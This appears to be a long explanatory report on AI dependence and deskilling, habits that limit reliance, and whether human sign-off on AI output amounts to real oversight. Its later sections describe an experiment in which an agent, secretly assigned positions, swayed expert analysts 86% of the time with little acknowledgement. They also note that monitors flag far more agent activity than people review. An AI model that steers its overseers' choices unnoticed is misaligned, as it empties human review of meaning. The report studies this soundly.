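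Other workers have kept what they gained from using AI. Yao describes a study of a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than they did before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, the senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting tool did better than their colleagues on a later task without it. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. Some juniors may have learned from the drafts while others just handed them in.

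Yao's own study covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. The site doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for traces AI use would leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer hurried corrections. Since ChatGPT's release, users with more of these traces have improved slightly less than those with fewer, with a gap of about 6% of the average gain. The gap wasn't clear among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants who reached the main university contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern did somewhat better there.

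Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who have AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to help them practise. But programmers who are improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt, with or without AI, so improvement alone could explain the good contest results.

### Essays and brain activity

Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, describes a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT in which 54 volunteers wrote short essays while wearing caps that measured electrical signals from their brains. Some used ChatGPT, some used Google and some worked unaided. The ChatGPT users had the lowest connectivity between brain regions and the unaided writers had the highest. The ChatGPT users also found it harder to quote from their own essays afterwards.

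The brain recordings don't show damage. Someone who lets a machine do most of a task will use her brain less for it, and Kosmyna accepts that lower activity needn't mean that a person wasn't involved. The trouble with quoting is more informative, but it would also happen to anyone who had copied from a book. The study had only 18 people in each group, which is too few for precise estimates.

A larger experiment without brain recordings supports the same conclusion. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun had about 1,100 volunteers research how to plant a vegetable garden, using either ChatGPT or a web search, and then write advice for someone else. The ChatGPT users wrote shorter advice with fewer facts.

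In an extra session, Kosmyna's team asked some of the unaided writers to rework an essay with ChatGPT, and their brain connectivity stayed high. Only 18 people took part in that session, so the result is at most a hint that it matters whether people think for themselves before using AI.

### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer, with little or no scrutiny, in place of one's own judgement. It is narrower than letting an adviser decide even what counts as a good outcome, and it differs from ordinary offloading because the person doesn't monitor the result.

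The researchers tested this idea in three experiments with about 1,370 people, using puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. For example, a pen and a notebook cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to answer some puzzles wrongly. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it did 25 percentage points better than people without it. When it was wrong, they did 15 points worse. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

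One of the two later experiments added time pressure, and the other added immediate feedback and payment for correct answers. These changes affected how well people did overall, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate. People who trusted AI more, or enjoyed thinking less, were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

Following the chatbot may have been reasonable. If it is right in a share p of cases, the figures from the first experiment imply an average change of 25p − 15(1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above 37.5%. Most chatbots are right far more often than that, so people would gain from having one even if they never checked it. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a person who feels surer after a wrong answer won't know which answers to check.

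AI can mislead experts too. Yao cites a study in which both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice. In another study, recruiters who got a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to it and stopped improving. This fits Engin and colleagues' warning that people defer more to software as it improves.

### Emotional dependence

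People can also become attached to a chatbot, and studies of this measure loneliness and longing instead of test scores. The best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, came from MIT and OpenAI in March 2025. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type to it, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

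In a month-long trial of ChatGPT, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't set how long anyone used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The comparisons the researchers did control gave mixed and less worrying results. People who used voice seemed to end up less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, yet tended to be less dependent. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether a month of ChatGPT is better or worse for people than a month without it.

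A larger set of trials by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, published in December 2025 and involving about 3,500 people, came closer to testing what makes a chatbot habit-forming. The researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user by adjusting its internal activity. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists call this a split between liking and wanting, and it also occurs in addiction. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, not with the most extreme one. A month of regular use brought no detectable benefit to people's mental or social wellbeing.

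This is the strongest evidence so far that a chatbot's design can produce attachment, because the researchers, not the users, set the level of exposure. It doesn't establish that the attachment was unhealthy. That depends on whether people lost friendships or the ability to make them, and a month is too short to observe much of either.

### Effects over years

No study has randomly given some people AI for several years and withheld it from others. In the experiments described here, researchers usually tested people on the same day or a week later. One of the longest delays was 45 days, in a trial of 120 students that Fan cites. Students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test. Nobody knows whether small losses like these add up over a career, level off or disappear once people practise again.

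Studies that cover long periods or many people generally can't measure skill. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show what a user could do without the chatbot a month later. Fan found only two large datasets with both usage and results, both from platforms with built-in tests. One was Yao's programming site, and the other was a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT became available, students on the learning platform spent less time on problems it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. This is what we would expect if some students were copying answers, but other things also changed in those years.

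The published studies may also give a distorted picture. Reviews cited by Fan found signs that journals favour positive results about ChatGPT in mathematics teaching. They also found that only 21% of 56 studies had enough participants to meet a basic statistical standard. Technical AI researchers have mostly left the subject to other fields. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 and found two about addiction to AI and none about deskilling (*Brainrot*, 2026), though psychologists and economists publish elsewhere.

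The models used in these studies are also old by now. Bastani's students used GPT-4, and the students at Middlebury and the programmers learning Trio used GPT-4o. All of them had to type questions and read the replies. An AI agent can finish the whole task while its user does something else, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less that way. But a better model could also explain things more clearly, which would help students who ask for explanations.

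Fan proposes a study that could answer some of these questions. Researchers would follow people who agree to share their chatbot records, randomly vary whether the chatbot gives them answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts, and periodically test them without the chatbot. Most of the methods already exist in research on tutoring software. The companies that run the chatbots would have to cooperate, and participants would have to accept a chatbot that sometimes doesn't give them the answer.

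## Ways of using AI that limit dependence

People can ask a chatbot for hints instead of answers without waiting for such a study. The table lists this and other habits that might limit dependence, with a grade for the evidence behind each. "Tested" means that a randomised experiment compared people who worked this way with people who didn't. "Inferred" means that an experiment tested something similar, and "plausible" means that there are good reasons for the habit but no experiment supports it.

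| Habit | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking, write down your own answer | Tested, with mixed results | Takes time, and can backfire in a hurry |
| Before asking, write down what a good choice would achieve | Plausible | A few minutes |
| When learning, ask for hints | Tested; better than asking for answers in most experiments | Slower, and too little help for some beginners |
| Ask for objections and missing considerations before a verdict | Inferred | Only works well once you have a view of your own |
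| Ask for explanations that you can check quickly | Inferred | Some answers have no quick check |
| When writing, have AI work on your ideas instead of pasting its text | Tested for how people feel about their work | More effort and less enjoyment at the time |
| Afterwards, check the claims that matter and a sample of the rest | Plausible | Time |
| Regularly do some work unaided, and keep score | Plausible | Slower work |

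### Thinking before seeing the advice

Hospitals use checklists and compulsory pauses to stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the same idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI system, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Sometimes the advice appeared immediately. In three other versions, people first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

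When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. In the versions that made people think first, they followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI chose the right ingredient for the same meals 49% of the time, so making people think first undid only part of the harm.

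Delaying the advice also didn't improve people's results overall. They found the right ingredient about as often whether or not they saw the advice at once (56% and 57%), presumably because those who thought first also turned down some good advice. The three versions worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to think that writing down an answer is better than waiting half a minute.

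Users found the three slower versions more complex, though on average they didn't clearly like them less. The more people liked or trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking also gained more from the slower versions, so the method may be least helpful to the people who need it most.

Thinking first also takes time, which people may not have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 Americans conflicting documents about contaminated land in a town and asked them to write an essay recommending a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The table shows their average essay scores, which mainly reflect how many valid arguments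 they made.

| Time allowed | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start clearly outscored those who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes the order reversed, although any single difference at that length could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that the extra 20 minutes added three or four points for people who began alone, but about one point for people who began with the chatbot. With 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

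Someone with ten minutes should therefore probably start with the AI, and someone with half an hour should start alone. But an essay can score well with arguments copied from a chatbot, so the hurried group's advantage may not mean they understood the problem better.

Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested another way of putting the person first. In a simulated stock market, 21 people invested on behalf of a cautious 40-year-old, using each of two AI tools in turn. One tool recommended funds, and the other asked them to write a plan with their reasons, then added comments to it. People took 45% of their trades from the first tool's recommendations, while only 23% of their trades with the second tool departed from their own plan. With the second tool, their investments were spread slightly better across countries but slightly worse across industries,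 though neither difference means much with so few people.

People took over 17 minutes with the second tool, about eight of them spent writing their plans, and under nine minutes with the first. Eleven people preferred the tool that made recommendations, and ten preferred the one that commented. At eight minutes a file, an officer with sixty files a day would spend her whole working day writing reasons. She could write them only for the few cases where the software proposes a cut.

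Writing down a view first can also make it harder to change. One investor said, "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy." *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, suggests that AI helps most when someone has a rough idea but is still working out the arguments for and against it. So it may be better to start with a few lines of notes than a full argument.

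Someone who doesn't yet know what to choose can still write down what a good choice would achieve. If Anne does this before she opens the chatbot, she is less likely to make her father's safety her only aim when the chatbot's answer begins with it.

### Asking for objections

The business school researcher Michael Gerlich, whom Frankel interviewed, suggests forming an interpretation before asking a chatbot to challenge it. Someone writing about the harm done by the French Revolution would ask for facts about this and other revolutions, rather than a list of harms. She would then interpret the facts herself before asking the chatbot what she has missed and how an opponent would reply. Gerlich's reason is that the first thing people hear strongly influences what they think afterwards, even when they believe they are being critical.

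The experiment by Zhi and colleagues gives this some support. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. They could ask the chatbot anything, so the experiment didn't specifically test asking for objections.

People seldom ask AI for objections unless something reminds them to. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, had 800 people prepare for a humanitarian negotiation from 15 documents. Some had no AI, some had an ordinary chatbot, and others had AI tools built around a checklist that professional negotiators use. The checklist covers matters such as where the two sides already agree and what the negotiator's own organisation can't concede. People with AI prepared more thoroughly than people without it, and those with the checklist tools did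 better than those with the chatbot. But people rarely asked the AI to challenge or verify its analysis, and the checklist tools didn't help them cover the risks of a proposed deal. A person's own list of standard questions should therefore include "What could go wrong?"

The wording of such questions may matter, but it is hard to say how. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a mistake. Before judging each draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to imagine changing one of its steps, some did both, and some did neither.

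People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was clear only when compared with people who imagined a change. Users found imagining a change more helpful, though. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions judged the drafts less accurately than people who got no question. Because these results conflict, the benefit of asking "What does this assume?" is plausible at best.

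### Explanations worth checking

Explanations of an AI system's answers have not helped people catch its mistakes as reliably as designers hoped. Across the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations and other common attempts to improve how people rely on AI helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. If a chatbot answers a question about a short text and adds a long explanation, reading the explanation takes as much work as reading the text, so many people read neither.

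In one study, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations from the AI did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved much more work, people who got explanations accepted fewer wrong exits. Explanations that were easier to understand helped more. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned more for finding the right one.

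The principle probably applies to other questions too, though few are much like mazes. If Anne wants to know what care a council must provide, she should ask the chatbot for the official page and the sentence that answers her question, because three paragraphs of reasoning won't help her much. She should then open the page herself in case the chatbot invented it.

### Checking a sample

Some of the students interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) used AI heavily at the start of an essay and less as they went on. They also tried to do the interpretation themselves. One used a search engine to check whether other sources agreed with the AI's claims. The philosopher Andy Clark, quoted by Frankel, thinks it is fairly safe to let AI gather public information as long as people double-check the results.

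A small random check often misses mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives Anne 30 facts, three of them wrong. If she checks five at random, she has a 43% chance of finding at least one mistake, and if she checks ten, a 72% chance. So she should first check the facts that could change her decision, and use a random sample only to judge how far to trust the rest. A second chatbot is a poor check because AI systems often make the same mistakes.

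### Writing with AI

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment with about 270 professionals, who each did a writing task alone, by developing their own ideas with AI, or by copying and pasting its answers. Everyone then did a second task alone. Pasting reduced people's sense that the work was theirs by nearly 20%, and their confidence and sense of meaning by nearly 10%. Developing their own ideas with AI made no real difference to any of these.

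The people who pasted were still less confident after the second task. The university's account suggests that this loss of confidence is hard to undo, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show how long the loss lasts. It also didn't test whether anyone wrote worse. People had enjoyed pasting more than writing by hand, so enjoyment is a poor guide to which habit to keep.

Smaller amounts of AI text may have a similar effect. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, and then a proposal and a cover letter with sentence-by-sentence AI suggestions. They found the proposal and cover letter easier to write, but their sense of ownership was about a point lower on a seven-point scale. Some of that gap may come from the kind of document, since an email can feel more personal than a proposal. When the suggestions imitated a writer's own style, people felt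 more ownership but also used more of the AI's words, so feeling that a text is yours is weak evidence that you wrote it.

Asking AI for an outline may influence a writer's work less than asking for a draft. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to write about a short story by O. Henry. Those who saw a complete AI answer moved closer to its wording, structure and tone, while those who saw an outline moved closer mainly in tone. But the complete answers were all for an analytical question and the outlines were all for a creative one, so the type of question could explain the difference.

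Welzel and Vincent also built an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's, and tested it with four students. One worked to lower the similarity scores, while another concluded from them that he could rely on the AI more.

### Which skills to keep

Nobody can keep every skill in practice. Three questions help to pick out the ones worth the effort:

1. Would anyone need the skill if the tool failed?
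2. Does anyone need it to check the tool?
3. Does the person value it for itself?

If the answer to all three questions is no, the skill is safe to lose. For most people, formatting a bibliography is one such skill. For the officer's ability to assess a resident, the answer to the first two questions is yes. Someone who loves speaking French has a reason to practise it even if her phone translates perfectly.

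Eric So, a professor at MIT's business school, gives similar advice in Stackpole's *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency. Here’s how to push back*. He wants people to stay able to recognise when AI tools are wrong and to act when they fail. This often takes less than the whole skill. A diner has to estimate to notice that a restaurant bill is absurd, but she doesn't need long division. A backup doesn't have to be a skill either. If Anne's phone broke, a paper list of Mr Doyle's tablets would do.

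The questions are harder to answer for a group. A council needs enough officers who can work without the software to cover a breakdown, but perhaps not every officer needs that ability. Beginners also find the questions hard, because they often can't tell which skills other skills depend on. A student who has never written a simple loop may struggle to spot the fault in a program that AI wrote for her.

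The officer could keep in practice by assessing one resident in twenty before she opens the draft. If she then reads the draft before deciding, the resident still gets the benefit of the software. To find out whether her skill is fading, she also has to record whether her assessments were right, and ten cases aren't enough. If her error rate had risen from 5% to 12%, she would still have a 28% chance of getting all ten right, against 60% if it hadn't risen. She would need to collect results over a year or more, checking her assessments against what later happened to the residents as well as against the software's answers.

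### Limits that students set themselves

For *Managing AI dependency* (2026), Harlan, Ly and Tsai spent eight months interviewing and surveying students of computing, design and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. Many feared becoming too dependent on AI, and some had made rules for themselves. They tried problems before turning to AI, alternated between working with it and without it, or checked its code line by line. One had gone back to writing certain pieces of code by hand. Others stuck to free versions, and one of them feared that a paid subscription would lead to overuse.

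A student who refuses to pay for an AI model doesn't have to resist temptation every time she gets stuck. But a free model may be worse, so she could have more mistakes to catch.

Students also commonly used AI to start their work by asking it for ideas or an outline, which is nearly the opposite of trying first. The results from Zhi and colleagues suggest that students with plenty of time lose something by starting this way, though those who would otherwise struggle to start may not.

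Harlan and colleagues find the students' caution encouraging, but the study relied on students' self-reports and didn't test what they could do unaided. It shows that such rules are practical enough for busy students to adopt, though it is still unknown whether the rules preserve any skill.

### Learners, professionals and people in distress

**Learners** should do the part they are trying to learn and can hand over much of the rest. A student practising proofs can let AI tidy her layout, but should attempt the proof before asking for a hint. If the hint doesn't help, she should ask for an explanation, because beginners often need more than a hint. The next day she should try a similar problem with the chatbot closed, since good homework is weak evidence of what she has learned. She can also tell the chatbot to act as a tutor that doesn't give answers, which is easy to do but just as easy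 to undo when a deadline is near.

**Professionals** usually have to finish the work as well as learn from it, so they need to choose where to slow down. The best places are decisions that could do serious harm and tasks that keep them practiced at spotting mistakes. For these, they should form a view before reading the AI's advice. When they don't have time for that, they can start with the AI and use the time they save to check the facts that matter most. For routine work that passes none of the three questions about skills, they can just use the tool.

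**People in distress or isolation** need different advice, and there is less evidence for it. Anyone who may be in danger, from themselves or from someone else, should contact emergency services, a crisis line or a person nearby straight away. A chatbot can help find the number, but another person should also know about the danger.

A lonely person who abruptly stops using a chatbot could lose their only conversation of the day. It seems wiser to add human contact before cutting down, for instance by using the chatbot to find a lunch club or rehearse a call to a sister. A plain assistant is probably safer than one that behaves like a friend, because Kirk and colleagues' trials found that relationship-seeking models made people more attached. It may also help to wait until the next morning before sending any message that a chatbot helped write in anger or grief, since some users have regretted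 sending theirs. Only the advice about plain assistants is inferred from trial evidence, and the other suggestions are only plausible.

Some people should use AI more. Lauren Richmond, a psychologist quoted by Frankel, says that people with cognitive decline may benefit from handing mental work to a tool. If Mr Doyle begins to forget to take his tablets, a reminder will help him more than memory practice would.

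### How Anne could decide

Anne has a free evening and no deadline, so before she opens the chatbot, she writes down on paper why she might offer her father the room. She is afraid that he will fall, and she would never forgive herself if he lay there all night. She also writes that she dreads losing her weekends. Underneath, she notes that a good arrangement would keep him safe at night, let him see people he likes, and allow her to keep her job.

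She then asks the chatbot for facts: how much notice her father's landlord needs, what a stairlift costs, and what would happen to his home care if he moved to her area. She doesn't ask whether he should move. The chatbot answers that his care would continue unchanged. Her plan depends on this, so she rings her own council and learns that it would reassess him and might offer fewer hours. She doesn't check the price of the stairlift, because a few hundred pounds either way wouldn't change her mind.

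Next she gives the chatbot her reasons and asks what she has left out and what someone who disagreed would say. She tells it not to recommend anything. Its reply mentions that her notes cover what her father would gain by moving but not what he would leave behind. She can't work that out from home, so on Saturday she drives over to see him.

Mr Doyle tells her that the nights frighten him, that on Fridays he walks to the shop, where everyone knows his name, and that he doesn't want to be a burden. She admits she is worried about her weekends. Neither of them knows how they would get on in the same house.

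Anne could go back to the chatbot with all this, but it can't add any more facts. She decides to offer her father the room for a month and keep his flat in the meantime, so either can change their mind. He says he'll come after Christmas.

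## Whether the person who signs off is really deciding

Anne had a free evening and a Saturday to decide. The officer who approves Mr Doyle's nine hours may have only a few minutes, and she can click "approve" without opening his file. This is a serious practical objection to reserving decisions for people. A council can obey a rule that a human must decide, and have a signature on every file, while the software's output determines the result in each case. Such a rule may be worse than none, because residents and councillors will believe that somebody checked.

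Economists noticed the same problem in companies long before AI. In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control over the decision). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, applies this distinction to AI agents. When agents prepare the options and recommendations, the people who sign off tend to approve what they are given. A law that gives the officer formal authority doesn't ensure that she has time to use it.

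### Three and a half minutes a file

Suppose budget cuts double her load from 60 files a day to 120. In a seven-hour day, she then has three and a half minutes for each file. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so she can read roughly 840 words about Mr Doyle, enough for the software's draft and perhaps one letter from his doctor. If his carers write only 20 words a day, a year of their notes is 7,300 words, which would take her about half an hour to read.

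She can therefore notice a contradiction within the draft, but not a fact that the software left out. If she spent half an hour on each file, she would finish 14 a day, and the council would need eight or nine officers to do the work it now gives her. If the council won't pay for them, it has in effect chosen to let the software decide most cases.

Reviewers at AI companies see an even smaller share of the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them.

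### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Even with more time, reviewers may accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that looks for signs of cancer. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software, perhaps because they looked less carefully wherever it had found nothing. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result is a reason not to assume that expertise protects a reviewer.

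People are also bad at recognising their own bias. In another study that The Transmitter describes, researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The false prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property itself and their professional judgement. If a council asks its officers whether they think for themselves, they will probably say yes whether or not it is true.

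Automation bias doesn't affect every reviewer, and some ignore good AI advice. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish family doctors estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. They gave an AI diagnosis less weight than an equally informative rapid test. Doctors have used rapid tests for years, so they may come to trust AI as much once they are used to it.

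A reviewer may also disagree with the machine and approve its output anyway. From 2014, a Polish system sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Clerks lacked time, and some feared having to explain a change to their supervisors. Mr Doyle's officer will face the same pressure if approving nine hours takes one click but choosing fourteen requires a written justification.

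The way her screen presents the options can influence her too. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game in which people chose between baskets of prizes. When one basket was already selected, they kept it about 88% of the time. This was often sensible, because they had to give something up to learn what the baskets held. It would be just as sensible for an officer with three and a half minutes to keep the default set by the council's software. The software could also offer her only eight, nine or ten hours, leaving out fourteen.

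### An experiment with a hidden coin toss

The best evidence on whether experts decide for themselves comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

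The analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation:

- whether to measure the crop per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms before and after they enrolled, or compare enrolled farms with others and adjust for their differences;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on all members;
- whether to count every farm equally or give large producers more weight.

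Both options were defensible each time, and each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. A secret coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers instructed it to argue honestly, to falsify nothing and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

The analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*). But even when analysts had already taken the opposite side, 60% switched to the agent's.

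When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and nobody guessed that the agent's views had been assigned.

A coin toss also decided which final recommendation the agent favored, but this had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. By then the agent hardly needed to argue about the recommendation. The four earlier coin tosses alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

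Both options were reasonable, so none of the analysts made a mistake by following the agent. But the agent would have talked most of them into the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. Their signatures were therefore weak evidence that an independent expert had preferred the recommended option.

This matters more when many organisations use the same model. When the agent was not told to take sides, it picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus, in which many teams seem to agree independently but have all adopted one model's preferences.

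People may defer less in ordinary work than they did in the trial. The researchers had told the agent to argue for one side, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Almost a third had two years' experience of such work or less. More experienced analysts weren't reliably better at resisting the agent, but a trial of only 50 people could easily have missed a difference. The researchers also registered their plan for analysing the results only after the first 17 participants had started.

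The AI may well have improved the work in other ways. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it. The 55% figure comes from only 11 people, who had chosen to work without AI (凤凰网, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, 2026), so the true gap may be much smaller. A reviewer who only looks for errors would probably have approved most of the AI-assisted reports. Turner describes the danger as an analysis that looks sound but depends on choices its author barely considered (*AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

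### Rules that assume people can oversee machines

Lawmakers often require human oversight without checking whether it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Most justify oversight by appealing to values such as dignity, but rarely cite evidence that it protects those values.

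Green argues that these policies have two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Because the policies assume that they can, a government may feel safe adopting a bad algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. Nowak, whose aid software may queue families but never reject them, cites Green's work as a reason not to treat his human reviewers as a guarantee.

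Review can still be useful despite the first flaw. In the earlier calculation, an officer who caught only 30% of the software's mistakes still saved more than she cost, though it would be wrong to describe her as a safeguard against the other 70%.

The meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier suggests that people improve on an AI's results mainly when they are better at the task to begin with. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together performed, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

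Vaccaro and colleagues give one example in which people improved on an AI system's accuracy and one in which they reduced it. People identified birds correctly in 81% of photographs, an AI system in 73%, and the two together in 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time, because people overruled the AI too often when it was right. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

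Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's language models, but newer results are partly consistent with them. In the 2024 trial described earlier, doctors with a language model scored well below the model alone. The losses also came mainly from tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

If the council's software becomes more accurate than its officers, an officer's review may therefore add nothing if she always agrees with it, and leave more residents worse off if she often disagrees. The reasons for keeping her would then have to be ones that don't depend on accuracy, such as respect for Mr Doyle or a choice between aims. But those reasons apply only if she forms her own view, which she can't do in three and a half minutes.

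### The moral crumple zone

An officer who approves decisions without forming a judgement can still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame for events she had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

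One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made bad mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and it returned control to them when flying was especially difficult.

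The person nearest to an automated system's failure sometimes deserves part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver was the only one who faced criminal charges.

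Green expects oversight rules to encourage this, because suppliers and agencies can blame the low-level official who approved the output. Babushkina puts more responsibility on that official. She argues that AI doesn't excuse anyone from evaluating the reasons for a decision, and that people who let their own understanding decay may be to blame for it, unless somebody deceived or forced them. This is fair to an officer who has an hour and doesn't use it, but if the council gives her only three and a half minutes, the director of care who set that workload should answer for the decisions.

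### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in total and saw grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

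*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a system supplied by Palantir that helps analyse intelligence and pick targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds. Many people can assess targets at the same time, so each target may have had much longer, but the pace raises the same question as the officer's 120 files.

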